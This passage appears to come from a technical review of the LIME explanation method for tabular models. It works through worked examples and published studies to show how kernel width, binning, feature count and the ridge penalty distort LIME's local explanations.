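The lender can illustrate this with an applicant who earns 60. For exactly normal incomes with mean 50 and standard deviation 20, the third quartile bin runs from 50 to 63.5, with a midpoint of about 56.7. The critical width is then about 0.69 standard deviations. With the model's slope fixed at 10 points per standard deviation, the theorem gives these coefficients:

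| Kernel width (standard deviations) | Centre of the neighbourhood | Income coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 55.0 | +1.3 |
| 0.69 | 56.7 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 58.0 | −1.1 |

The negative coefficient reflects a correct comparison, even though it seems wrong for a model whose output rises with income. With a narrow kernel, most of the weighted points outside the bin represent people who earn slightly more than 63.5, and earning between 50 and 63.5 is a disadvantage compared with earning that much.

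With quartile bins and normal data, a critical width exists for about 24% of instances on any given feature, those in the outer halves of the two middle bins. All of these widths are below one standard deviation, so a wide kernel avoids them.

The package's default weights prevent this kind of cancellation for linear models. They depend only on whether a point shares the applicant's bin, so LIME weights the other three income bins equally at any width. The width therefore has no effect on a linear model's coefficients. It can still affect the coefficients for a nonlinear model, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows a kernel regressor for which one coefficient changes sign as the width varies.

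The bins can still make a linear coefficient vanish. The same paper explains an instance near the middle of training data spread evenly between −10 and 10. With four bins, the averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, so the coefficient for an instance in the third bin is 3.3 times the true slope. With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The instance falls in the middle bin, whose average equals the mean of the others, so the coefficient is zero. In the experiment, changing from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

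Skewed data can produce the same effect at the default four bins. In the earlier example of exponential incomes with mean 50, the average income between the median (34.7) and the upper quartile (69.3) is exactly 50, the same as the overall average. If LIME drew real incomes within each bin, everyone in that range would get an income coefficient of zero from the lender's linear formula. LIME instead draws from a truncated normal, which makes the result slightly worse. Cutting off the bell curve at 69.3 removes its lower tail and raises the top bin's average from 119 to about 134. An applicant who earns 60 then gets about −2 points for income, and one who earns 70 gets about +53.

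### The surrogate's error at the instance

A binned surrogate's prediction for the instance is the intercept plus all the coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that for a linear model this total approaches

f(μ̃) − Σⱼ aⱼ θⱼ / αⱼ

Since μ̃ⱼ − θⱼ/αⱼ is the average value inside the bin, the expression is simply the model's output for a person who is average within each of the instance's bins. The error at the instance is therefore

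Σⱼ aⱼ × (average value in the bin − ξⱼ)

The error is zero only if the instance equals those averages or the errors from different features cancel. Sampling more perturbed points doesn't reduce it. When Garreau and von Luxburg repeated the f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂ experiment 100 times, the errors clustered around the predicted error, away from zero.

The default weights give the same kind of error, such as the gap between 69.5 and 66 points in the loan example. The surrogate predicts 69.5 points for every applicant in the same two bins, but the model gives 60.5 points to someone who earns 63 and owes 6, and 90 points to someone who earns 110 and owes nothing.

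Thinner bins reduce the error because the model varies less inside them. Unbinned mode removes it for linear models, apart from the effect of the ridge penalty. For curved models a small error remains, and its size doesn't reliably show how accurate the slope is. For the score income²/100, the unbinned surrogate predicts 50 points at an income of 70, where the model gives 49, even though the surrogate's slope is 15% too low.

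## When the neighbourhood is not local

A LIME explanation becomes less local as the centre of its effective neighbourhood moves away from the instance. In the two-column loan table, the neighbourhood of an applicant who earns 70 was centred on an income of 59.4. Most real tables have more columns, and at the default kernel width each extra column moves the centre further from the instance. A narrower kernel moves it back but gives weight to too few perturbed points.

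### The default width in wider tables

In unbinned mode with standardised features, the training mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the formula for the centre μ̃ reduces to ξ/(1 + ν²). The default width is 0.75√d, which makes ν² equal to 0.5625d. The centre therefore keeps this share of the instance's distance from the mean:

1 / (1 + 0.5625d)

The variance of the neighbourhood on each feature is ν²/(1 + ν²), which approaches the variance of the training data as d grows. The last column of the table shows LIME's slope for the model f(x) = x₁² at an instance with x₁ = 3, where the true slope is 6.

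| Features | Default width | Share of distance kept | Standard deviation of neighbourhood | LIME's slope (true slope 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 64% | 0.60 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 47% | 0.73 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1.68 | 26% | 0.86 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 15% | 0.92 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 4.11 | 6% | 0.97 | 0.3 |

With ten features, LIME returns a slope of 0.9, which is the model's slope at x₁ = 0.45. That point is close to the average row of the table and far from the instance, which is at x₁ = 3. Someone who reads 0.9 as the effect of a small change at the instance is wrong by a factor of more than six.

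Extra columns widen the neighbourhood even if the model ignores them. Suppose the lender adds eight columns that the score does not use, such as shoe size. The centre of the applicant's neighbourhood drops from an income of 59.4 to 53.0, and its standard deviation rises from 14.6 to 18.4, close to the training data's 20. For the curved score income²/100, LIME's slope falls from 1.19 to 1.06 points per thousand, while the true slope stays at 1.4.

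The default kernel width grows with √d because squared distances add up over the features, so a typical perturbed point is much further from the instance in a table with ten columns than in one with two. At a fixed width, nearly all the weights would be close to zero. The wider kernel keeps them usable, but it is almost flat along any single feature. With ten features, a point three standard deviations from the instance on one feature and identical on the other nine still has a weight of 0.45.

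With `sample_around_instance` on, LIME returns the correct slope of 6 for x₁², but its samples still have a standard deviation of 0.92 and spread nearly as widely as the whole training set.

### The binned neighbourhood covers most of the table

In binned mode the squared distance is the number of features on which the bins differ, so it can never exceed d. A point that differs on every feature has the weight

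exp(−d / (2 × 0.5625d)) = exp(−0.889) ≈ 0.41

The d cancels. The farthest possible point has 41% of the instance's weight whether the table has two columns or two hundred. (*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives the default width as √(0.75d) instead, which would raise this weight to 0.51.)

With ten features, a random point shares the instance's bin on 2.5 features on average. More than 99% of points share six or fewer, which gives them weights between 0.41 and 0.70. Only about one random point in a million shares all ten bins, so a sample of 5,000 perturbed points almost never includes one besides the instance itself.

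The weighting makes little difference to a sample like this. A quarter of the points fall in the applicant's income bin, and after weighting they carry 27% of the total weight. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), a framework for describing explanation methods in a standard form, notes that binning before sampling makes LIME's sample look more global than local and that the weighting counterbalances this, but at the default width the effect is very weak. LIME therefore compares income bins over nearly the full range of the other features.

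### Jumps at the bin edges

A binned explanation uses the instance's exact values only in the one perturbed point that is the instance itself. Two instances in the same box get the same sampling distribution, the same ones and zeros, and the same weights. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* proves that their explanations therefore agree, up to sampling noise.

The loan table has 4 × 4 = 16 boxes, so LIME can give the lender's applicants only 16 different explanations. Suppose the lender added a bonus of 20 points for incomes above 90. Two applicants with the same debt who earn 85 and 95 would then score 25 points apart, but LIME would give them the same explanation.

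At the edge of a box the opposite happens. When an instance crosses from one income bin into the next, the points in the old bin change from 1 to 0 on income and the points in the new bin change from 0 to 1. Each bin holds a quarter of the points, so half of them get a new code, although the model's outputs for them are the same as before. For a linear model, the coefficient jumps by

4/3 × slope × (average in the new bin − average in the old bin)

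At an income of 62 this is 4/3 × 0.5 × (77 − 55) ≈ 14.7 points, which explains the difference between the coefficients of 3.3 and 18 that two applicants with almost equal incomes received earlier. Crossing an income edge also changes the weights, so it can alter the coefficient for debt if the effect of one feature depends on another.

Many instances are close to an edge. Each feature has three inner edges, so about 6% of the training rows lie within one percentile of an edge on any given feature. With ten independent features, about 46% of rows lie that close to an edge on at least one.

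The bin edges also depend on which rows are in the training data. Garreau and von Luxburg found that 500 rows were enough to bring the estimated quartiles very close to the true ones. They note an exception for an instance right at an edge, where a tiny shift in the quartile changes the coding of all the perturbed points. Unbinned mode has no such jumps, because the weights change smoothly as the instance moves.

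### Why a narrower kernel is no cure

Users can set a narrower kernel width. In unbinned mode, ν = 0.5 puts the centre of the weighted sample 80% of the way from the mean to the instance, whatever the number of features. But LIME still draws its points from the same distributions, and with ten features hardly any of them land near the instance. Narrowing the kernel reduces the weight of distant points without adding nearby ones.

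The effective sample size measures how much information is left:

n_eff = (Σᵢ πᵢ)² / Σᵢ πᵢ²

The effective sample size, n_eff, ranges from 1, when one point has all the weight, to n, when all n weights are equal. A weighted average with an effective sample size of 30 is about as noisy as a plain average of 30 points.

The most favourable instance is one at the training mean, where the perturbed points are densest. Averaging the weights and the squared weights over the normal distribution gives, for the n random points,

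n_eff ≈ n × ( ν√(2 + ν²) / (1 + ν²) )ᵈ

For ν = 0.5 the bracket is 0.6, so each feature reduces the effective sample size by 40%. With ten features, 0.6¹⁰ is about 0.006, so 5,000 points have an effective sample size of about 30, from which the surrogate has to estimate ten slopes and an intercept.

The ridge penalty then distorts the slopes. A penalty of λ = 1 is harmless when the weights add up to thousands, but at ν = 0.5 the average weight is only 0.00032 and the random points have a total weight of 1.6. The instance adds a weight of 1, but it sits at the centre of the neighbourhood and so says nothing about the slope. When the features are independent, the penalty multiplies each slope by approximately

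S / (S + λ), where S = total weight × variance of the neighbourhood

Here S is 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 and the factor is 0.32/1.32 ≈ 0.24. If the model's true slope is 10, LIME's estimate is about 2.4.

The next table shows the same calculation for other widths, with ten features and 5,000 points. The second column applies to any instance, and the last two are for an instance at the mean.

| Kernel width | Share of distance kept | Effective sample size | Slope left after the penalty |
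|---|---|---|---|
| 2.37 (default) | 15% | 4,460 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 1,190 | 99% |
| 0.75 | 64% | 360 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 30 | 24% |
| 0.25 | 94% | 1 to 3 | under 0.1% |

Results are worse for most rows. With ten features, a typical row's squared distance from the mean is about 10. At ν = 0.5, one or two perturbed points hold most of the random points' weight for such a row, and the penalty shrinks the slope to roughly 1% of its size or less. Turning on `sample_around_instance` makes every instance as favourable as one at the mean, but no better. Drawing more points helps, but even at the mean it would take more than 800,000 queries to match the information in 5,000 equally weighted points.

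Binned mode has the same shortage. At ν = 0.5 with ten features, the random points have a total weight of about 0.14, compared with a penalty of 1. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* warns that its formulas are hard to use in practice for widths below 1 with more than about ten features, because the coefficients settle too slowly and the penalty begins to matter. Even with unlimited points, a narrow kernel could only shrink a binned neighbourhood to the instance's box, so it could not resolve any variation within that box.

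### What happens to explanations as the width changes

With few features, a range of widths can work. Kopper, in *LIME and Neighborhood*, tested the R version of LIME without binning on a random forest. The training data had one feature with a wave-shaped effect and one of pure noise. Near one chosen instance, a line with a slope of −4.5 described the forest well, and LIME found that line at a width of 0.08. At a width of 2, it returned an average slope of +0.64, so increasing the feature appeared to raise the prediction instead of lowering it.

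Kopper then simulated three correlated features. The first had a slope of 5 up to a certain value and no effect beyond it. Only kernel widths between about 0.1 and 0.7 recovered the local slope. Wider kernels mixed the two slopes, and below 0.1 the coefficients varied wildly over 100 repetitions. The usable range was narrower when the effect had two bends instead of one.

On real data, there was sometimes no width at which the explanation was both stable and local. Kopper explained a random forest's predictions of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., and recorded which three features LIME selected at each width. For one day, the selection was stable and distinct from the global one at widths between 0.5 and 1. For many other days, the explanations went straight from unstable to global as the width increased. Nobody knows the correct local explanation for those days, so the test can't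 show whether LIME missed a good one or the forest was too irregular to have one. Kopper recommends the smallest width that gives stable coefficients, and a method called OptiLIME automates the search for such a width.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, used artificial data to separate local features from global ones. They generated eight features and divided the data into six groups with a decision tree that split on the first three. A different set of three features determined the label in each group. They trained a random forest and a gradient boosting model (which adds up many small trees) on the data, ran LIME 100 times on one point from each group, and counted how often it selected each feature.

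LIME mostly selected the three splitting features, even in groups where other features determined the label. For one such point, Zhang and colleagues reduced the spread of the perturbed points to a tenth. LIME then selected the three local features for both the random forest and gradient boosting. It no longer selected the first splitting feature for the random forest, but still did for gradient boosting.

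They changed the spread of the sampled points and left the kernel unchanged, which avoids the shortage of nearby points. The evidence for this remedy is thin because it comes from a single point in one of the groups. The description of the data also seems incomplete. If the inputs run from 0 to 1 and the active coefficients are all 1, as the paper states, its labelling rule would give every row the same label.

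In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and ran LIME 50 times on each of two high-risk defendants. LIME selected the same five features for both, including race, age and number of prior offences, with little variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues consider these explanations trustworthy because they are so consistent. A neighbourhood that covers most of the data would produce the same consistency, because LIME would describe almost the same population for both defendants.

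Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, describe LIME's failure at narrow widths as a paradox. The model should be simpler in a smaller neighbourhood and the surrogate more accurate, yet the surrogate stopped working. They explained a random forest trained on wine measurements, with binning off. At a width of 0.1, all the coefficients were zero. At 0.75 and 100, some were nonzero, but the two widths ranked the features differently. For the two wines plotted in the paper, the surrogate accounted for at most 60% of the variation in the forest's outputs at any width.

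A random forest alone is a poor test of this, because its output is made of flat steps and the correct slope is zero almost everywhere. But Gaudel and colleagues also plotted the weights, and at a width of 0.1 nearly all the weight was on the instance itself. The wine data have 13 features. For an instance at the training mean, 5,000 random points would have a total weight of less than a billionth, against a ridge penalty of 1, so any model would get coefficients of zero.

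### Drawing points near the instance

LIME first draws the points and then weights them. Gaudel and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the separation of these two steps, which their replacement, s-LIME, removes. The name stands for "smoothed LIME", and the method is unrelated to S-LIME, a stabilised version of LIME. For tabular data, s-LIME is nearly the same as C-LIME, but it also limits the number of features. As the standard deviation σ of its points around the instance shrinks, the coefficients approach the model's gradient at the instance.

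Gaudel and colleagues compared the two methods, setting each to the width that gave it the highest average R² on the test instances. For models whose important features were known, they also measured recall, the share of those features that the explanation included.

| Data and model | R², s-LIME | R², LIME | Recall, s-LIME | Recall, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
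| Diabetes, logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| COMPAS, decision tree | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes, decision tree | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The two methods used different widths, so their R² values describe regions of different sizes, and almost any smooth model is nearly linear in a small enough region. Recall is the fairer comparison, and by that measure s-LIME does clearly better on the logistic regressions but gains almost nothing on the trees. A tree's slope is zero almost everywhere, so s-LIME with a small σ returns only zeros, which are accurate but useless. The user then has to choose a larger σ, and for complex models the best σ can differ between instances. For a neural network that classified the brightness curves of stars, the best widths for three instances were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02.

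Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *Glime*, separate the shortage of weight from the location of the points, two problems that a narrow kernel combines. Their framework, GLIME, solves the first problem by building the weights into the sampling. If LIME draws a point with probability P and gives it weight π, GLIME draws it with probability proportional to π × P and gives every point a weight of 1. As the number of points grows, the two methods' best-fitting lines converge, provided the penalty is adjusted to match.

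In unbinned mode, this would mean drawing points directly from the effective neighbourhood. With ten features and ν = 0.5, all 5,000 points would count fully and S would rise from 0.32 to 1,000, so a penalty of 1 would no longer matter. But the neighbourhood would not move. At the default width, its centre would still lie at only 15% of the instance's distance from the mean, and LIME's slope for x₁² would still be 0.9. Tan and colleagues address the location in a separate version, GLIME-Gauss, which draws equally weighted points from a normal distribution around the instance, as s-LIME does.

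Their experiments used images, where the shortage is extreme. At LIME's default width for images, 0.25, a copy of a 20-patch image gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷ if one patch is removed and about 10⁻⁷⁰ if half of them are. The tests covered 100 ImageNet photographs and two neural networks. Tan and colleagues measured stability by comparing the 20 most important patches from runs with different random seeds, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of patches that two lists share by the number that appear in either. LIME scored about 0.4 with more than 2,000 altered copies per image, while both versions of GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400. LIME's R² was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5. At a width of 5, removing the weights or the penalty made little difference to LIME's stability.

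Tan and colleagues also state that LIME needs exponentially more samples than GLIME, but their theorems only give a number of samples that is enough for each method. The number for LIME is exponentially larger, but LIME may need fewer. The experiments are better evidence of the gap, though they used images at a very narrow width. For tables at the default width, 5,000 points give an effective sample size of more than 4,000, so there is little shortage of samples.

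Points can also be drawn from a ball around the instance. The procedure picks a random direction and then a distance r, with probability density proportional to rᵈ⁻¹ times the kernel's value at r. The factor rᵈ⁻¹ is needed because, in d dimensions, a thin shell's volume grows with its radius at that rate. With a Gaussian kernel, this again gives a normal distribution centred on the instance, but cut off at a chosen radius. The cut-off guarantees that no point lies outside the region the user wants to describe.

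*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) searches for the part of a classifier's decision boundary nearest to the instance and places the points there. It collects pairs of points that lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary, then fits a logistic regression to them. The coefficients describe what separates the two classes at the boundary. For an instance far inside its class, they may have little to do with the model's slope at the instance.

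Khadka and colleagues tested four variants on six public datasets, with three types of neural network for each. The fidelity scores below are R² values. To measure stability, they added a little noise to the instance and calculated the Jaccard index between the top five features before and after.

| Method | Average fidelity | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| ABLE (four variants) | 0.831 to 0.906 | 0.901 to 0.932 |
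| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 |

An ABLE variant had the highest fidelity in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset and network. The largest gap was on forest-cover data, where the best variant scored 0.972 and LIME scored 0.026. On census income data with one of the networks, LIME scored higher, with 0.946 compared to 0.874 for the best variant.

The fidelity gap is hard to interpret because Khadka and colleagues scored each method on points from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's test points lay within 0.2 standard deviations of the instance, where a smooth model is nearly straight, while LIME's were spread much more widely. The stability gap doesn't have this problem, but it is small, and GLIME is slightly more stable than the weakest ABLE variant. Three of the four ABLE variants also need the model's gradients, which a user who can only query the model doesn't have. The fourth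 needs only queries, but it had the lowest average fidelity, 0.831.

### No neighbourhood suits every question

All of these methods change the neighbourhood, and in its own study each scores well on the neighbourhood it uses. Han and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable. In their account, LIME and seven other explanation methods all find the simple model that best matches f over some distribution of points, but they differ in the distribution and in how they measure the error.

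Their proof that no surrogate of a nonlinear model fits well in every neighbourhood starts with Δ, the smallest worst-case error that any linear surrogate can achieve over all possible inputs. Suppose that an explanation g fits the model almost perfectly in one neighbourhood. Since g is a linear surrogate, it must be wrong by at least Δ at some input, so it has a large maximum error in any neighbourhood that contains that input.

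The theorem shows that calling an explanation faithful is meaningless unless someone specifies the region. It doesn't show that any particular LIME explanation is bad for its purpose, because it concerns only the worst error, not the average. The proof also doesn't locate the bad neighbourhood, which could lie among inputs that no user would ask about.

LIME's surrogate can fit poorly at the instance it is meant to explain. For f(x) = x₁² with ten features, the surrogate at x₁ = 3 is approximately 0.64 + 0.91x₁, which predicts 3.4 at the instance, where the model gives 9. The tangent line at the instance, 6x₁ − 9, is exact there but predicts −9 for an average row, where the model gives 0. The tangent is better for showing what a small change would do. LIME's line is better for comparing the instance with the bulk of the data, a task for which the tangent is useless.

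One of the lender's applicants might ask, "Would another thousand a year help me?" Answering that requires a narrow neighbourhood around the applicant. If she asks, "Why did I score higher than most people?", the neighbourhood has to include most people. A rejected applicant who wants to know what separates her from those the lender accepts needs points near the decision boundary, which ABLE supplies. The default LIME neighbourhood would suit any of these questions only by accident, because its position depends on how many columns the table has.

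Han and colleagues also showed that which method does best in a test depends on the choice of neighbourhood. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features in World Health Organization data and explained its predictions for 100 test points. For each method, they altered the features that the explanation ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed, which should be little if the explanation is good. When they replaced those features with zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP and three other methods did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. For continuous features, they recommend methods that add continuous noise, such as C-LIME and SmoothGrad, because these recover the slopes of a linear model exactly.

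Moving the neighbourhood closer to the instance has its own drawback, because an explanation of a tiny region may reveal very little about the model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) defines an explanation as informative if learning it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could plausibly be. By this definition, a gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable. For example, the exact slope at an income of 70 does not restrict the model's output at 71 unless the user also knows some limit on how quickly the slope can change.

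## When the model is curved, stepped or interactive

Even when LIME samples from a sensible region, its explanation can still mislead, because a linear fit cannot reproduce every shape the model may have there. Changing only the model, while keeping the sampling and the default kernel width fixed, shows which shapes make the explanation misleading.

### A step near the instance

Suppose a model has one feature x, with a training mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It outputs 1 if x is above 0 and 0 otherwise. The instance is at x = 0.5, and LIME runs in unbinned mode at its default width of 0.75. The effective neighbourhood then has its centre at 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.6. As with the lender's step at an income of 50, the coefficient is the height of the jump times the neighbourhood's density at the step:

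1 × φ(0.32/0.6) / 0.6 ≈ 0.58

where φ is the standard normal density. The gradient at the instance is zero.

Whether 0.58 is an error depends on what the user wants to know. If they want the effect of a tiny change in x, the answer should be zero. But a model that ignores x completely also has a gradient of zero, so the gradient cannot show that the output collapses once x falls by 0.5. LIME's coefficient does show that x matters nearby, because it measures how much higher the outputs tend to be at points with a higher x across the whole neighbourhood.

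It is still a poor guide to any particular change:

| Change from x = 0.5 | Actual change in output | Change the surrogate predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Down 0.2 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Down 0.6 | −1 | −0.35 |
| Up 0.5 | 0 | +0.29 |

A straight-line model with a slope of 0.58 would get the same coefficient, although its output never jumps. Only the surrogate score would differ, at 1 for the line and 0.57 for the step. Changing the kernel width doesn't fix the problem either. The step's coefficient is about 0 at a width of 0.1, 0.25 at a width of 0.25, 0.60 at a width of 0.5 and 0.44 at a width of 2.

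In binned mode, with 0 as the median, the instance falls in the third bin, where every output is 1. One of the other three bins also has outputs of 1, so the coefficient is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. For normal data the label is "0.00 < x ≤ 0.67". Its lower edge happens to match the step, but the label would be the same if the step were at 0.3.

### A curve that turns

Unbinned mode has a different problem with curves that fall and then rise. Suppose a hospital's model scores risk as x², where x is a patient's temperature in standard deviations from the average. For a patient at x = 0.1, the true slope is 0.2 and LIME returns about 0.13. Both are small, so a reader would conclude that temperature hardly matters to this model, even though a temperature three standard deviations above or below average would raise the score from 0.01 to 9.

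Binned mode handles this case better. If temperatures are normally distributed, the scores LIME collects average about 0.13 in the patient's bin and 1.42 in the other three, so the coefficient is about −1.3. This tells the user that a temperature in this range lowers the risk compared with temperatures outside it, but not whether the danger lies above the range, below it or on both sides.

### Two features that only matter together

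A model with two features might output 1 when they have the same sign and 0 when they don't. In this example, both features have a median of zero, and LIME runs in its default binned mode. The instance being explained is (1, 1), where the output is 1. Changing the sign of either feature changes the output to 0, so the prediction depends on both.

The binned coefficient is again the average output inside the instance's bin minus the average outside it. With two columns, each differing bin multiplies a point's weight by 0.64. Among points that share the bin on the first feature, the output is 1 whenever the second feature is positive. Two of its four bins are positive, and one of those is the instance's own bin, with full weight:

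(1 + 0.64) / (1 + 3 × 0.64) ≈ 0.56

Points outside the bin are split equally among one positive bin, where the average is also 0.56, and two negative bins, where it is 0.44. Their average is 0.48, so the coefficient is 0.56 − 0.48 ≈ 0.08. By symmetry, the other feature has the same coefficient.

The surrogate predicts 0.62 at the instance and 0.53 after one feature leaves its bin, whereas the model's output can go from 1 to 0. The fit explains only about 1% of the variance.

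The 0.08 comes entirely from the kernel. If all samples had equal weight, each feature would be positive half the time, knowing one of them wouldn't help predict the output, and both coefficients would be exactly zero. Adding columns widens the default kernel, which makes the weights more equal. With ten columns, eight of them unused, the two coefficients fall to about 0.015. The random error of a single run with 5,000 points is about as large, so a decisive feature can easily look irrelevant or even get a negative coefficient. Halving the kernel width in the two-column case raises the coefficients to about 0.37.

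### Trees and their artefacts

Steps and interactions occur together in decision trees, which divide the inputs into rectangles and give each rectangle a constant output. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg work out exactly what binned LIME returns for such models. Since the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, it is enough to explain a model that outputs 1 inside one rectangle A and 0 elsewhere. A tree's explanation is then the sum of the explanations for its rectangles, each multiplied by the tree's output in that rectangle.

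Suppose that A lies within a single box of LIME's bins. (If a rectangle spans several boxes, one can cut it up along the bin edges.) Three quantities determine the coefficients:

- I is the probability that a point drawn in that box lands inside A.
- m is the number of features on which the instance's bin differs from A's.
- w = exp(−1/2ν²) is the factor by which each differing feature reduces a weight.

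With quartile bins and d features, the coefficient for feature j is

βⱼ = I wᵐ / (1 + 3w)ᵈ⁻¹ if the instance shares A's bin on feature j

βⱼ = −I wᵐ⁻¹ / (3 (1 + 3w)ᵈ⁻¹) if it does not

The number m counts differing bins and ignores how far apart they are. Suppose the lender used a second model, which gives a bonus of 10 points to anyone who earns more than 62 and owes at most 6, and nothing to anyone else. LIME's coefficients for three applicants would be:

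| Applicant | Bonus | Income coefficient | Debt coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 70, owes 4 | 10 | +3.4 | +3.4 |
| Earns 70, owes 20 | 0 | +2.2 | −1.1 |
| Earns 20, owes 20 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

The applicant who earns 70 and owes 20 gets no bonus, and no change in income alone would get her one. LIME still lists income first, with a coefficient of +2.2. She shares an income bin with the people who get the bonus, and LIME gives them 64% of full weight however large her debt is.

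Garreau and von Luxburg consider this an undesirable artefact. They demonstrated it with a tree trained on a function of two features with a single bump. The coefficient for the first feature stayed high at two instances far from the bump, where the tree was flat, because both instances had about the same value of that feature as the bump. Models built from Gaussian bumps, such as kernel regressors, produced the same pattern.

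They expect the artefacts to be less visible with many features, because an instance is less likely to line up with a given rectangle. This is true of rectangles with limits on many features, but instances inside such rectangles also get tiny coefficients. If the lender's bonus depended on ten features, even an applicant who received it would get coefficients below 0.0001.

A shallow tree's rectangles are bounded on only a few features, and adding columns to the table makes the artefact worse for such rectangles. If the lender's table had eight more columns that the bonus ignored, the default kernel would be wider and w would rise from 0.64 to 0.91. The income coefficient would be +2.7 for the applicant with the bonus and +2.4 for the one who earns 70 and owes 20, so LIME would barely distinguish between them on income. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest weights that depend on actual distances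 as a possible remedy.

### Models that switch between formulas

Sometimes one feature determines which others matter. A lender might judge employees by salary and the self-employed by their company's profits. An explanation for an employee should then leave profits out. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, tested LIME on an artificial model of this kind:

f(X) = X₁ + X₂ if X₆ ≤ 0

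f(X) = X₃ + X₄ if X₆ > 0

All six features were independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the model never used X₅. Amoukou and Brunel ran the LIME package at its default settings. They ignored X₆, took the two features with the largest attributions for each instance, and counted how often these were the two in the active formula. LIME found 53% of them.

Ruling out X₅ and guessing among the other four features would find 50%, so LIME did hardly better than guessing. The coefficient formula shows why. At the default width for six features, when an instance has a negative X₆, only 52% of its weighted points also have a negative X₆, so LIME mixes the two formulas almost equally. A feature's coefficient depends much more on whether its value is in an outer or a middle bin than on whether the model uses the feature for this instance.

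Narrowing the kernel to a width of 0.5 raises the share on the correct side to 81%, but the 5,000 points then provide only about as much information as 50 equally weighted ones.

Amoukou and Brunel also tested a version with squares and square roots, in which X₁₀ does the switching, and one in which pairs of features multiply each other and two features act as switches. They compared LIME with Shapley values, which Kernel SHAP estimates, and with LOCO, a global method that measures how much worse predictions get when a feature is left out. Their own method is called R-LOCO. The table gives the share of locally important features that each method found, averaged over 50 runs:

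| Model | LIME | Shapley values | LOCO | R-LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two linear formulas | 53% | 41% | 50% | 97% |
| Squares and square roots | 43% | 30% | 50% | 86% |
| Products of features | 44% | 44% | 50% | 67% |

R-LOCO looks for groups of instances that depend on the same features. It trains one model on all the features, then another for each feature with that feature left out. For every row of data, it records how much the error rises without each feature. It then clusters the rows by these increases and assigns a new instance to the nearest cluster. The explanation is that cluster's average rise in error for each feature.

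If a cluster lies entirely within the region where one formula applies, the attributions depend only on that formula. Rows from other regions bias the attributions in proportion to their share of the cluster, so good clusters are essential. In the linear case, R-LOCO found 100% of the important features when Amoukou and Brunel supplied the true regions, and 89% when they clustered the rows by their original values.

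The test suits R-LOCO well because the models consist of a few clearly separated regions and the scoring ignored the signs of the attributions, which LIME supplies and R-LOCO does not. R-LOCO also gives every instance in a cluster the same explanation. It would do much better than LIME on the sign-agreement model, because leaving out either feature makes the output unpredictable, but it couldn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of X₂ × sign(X₁), where a higher X₂ raises the output on one side of X₁ = 0 and lowers it on the other. The errors are the same on both sides, so the clustering can't separate the two sides. Amoukou and Brunel propose adding signed differences to the records that R-LOCO clusters.

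They go too far in claiming that LIME gives importance to features that have no influence on the model, even when the features are independent. Their evidence is non-zero LIME scores for X₁ and X₃ in a version of the switching model where both have coefficients of zero. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* proved that such features get zero apart from sampling noise, so these scores are probably noise, unless the coefficients are misstated. The 53% result doesn't depend on this claim, because it concerns features that the model uses for some instances but not others.

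### Replacing the straight line

If a straight line can't match the model, LIME could fit something more flexible. Shi, Du and Fan (2020) tried this early on in *An Extension of LIME with Improvement of Interpretability and Fidelity*, using a kernel method that fits curves to explain image and text classifiers. Two recent papers do the same for tabular data.

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) proposes HF-LIME (high-fidelity LIME), which draws points from a ball around the instance and fits a MARS (multivariate adaptive regression splines) surrogate. MARS builds its formula from hinges such as max(0, x − t), which is zero up to t and then rises in a straight line. Adding hinges produces a line with bends, and multiplying hinges of different features represents interactions.

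Shrestha and colleagues compared HF-LIME with LIME and with LEMON, an earlier method that draws points from the same kind of ball but fits a linear surrogate. They used five datasets (wine, diabetes, breast cancer, credit and liver disease), three types of classifier and six kernel widths. To measure fidelity, they drew 50,000 points around each instance and calculated the root mean squared error between the surrogate's predictions and the model's probabilities.

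HF-LIME's error was 65% lower than LIME's on average, and LEMON's was 47% lower, so most of the improvement came from changing where the points were sampled. Comparing HF-LIME with LEMON isolates the effect of the surrogate, which reduced the error by 32% relative to LEMON's.

LIME's errors were sometimes too large for curvature to be the main cause. For a neural network trained on the breast cancer data, LIME's error at the default width was 0.985, while always guessing a probability of 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5. LIME most likely did so badly because its line was fitted in one region and tested in another.

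The benefit of MARS also depends on the model being explained. At the default width, it reduced LEMON's error by 27% to 48% for random forests, whose outputs have many flat stretches and jumps. For neural networks, it reduced the error by only 4% on the diabetes and credit data and raised it from 0.228 to 0.287 on the breast cancer data.

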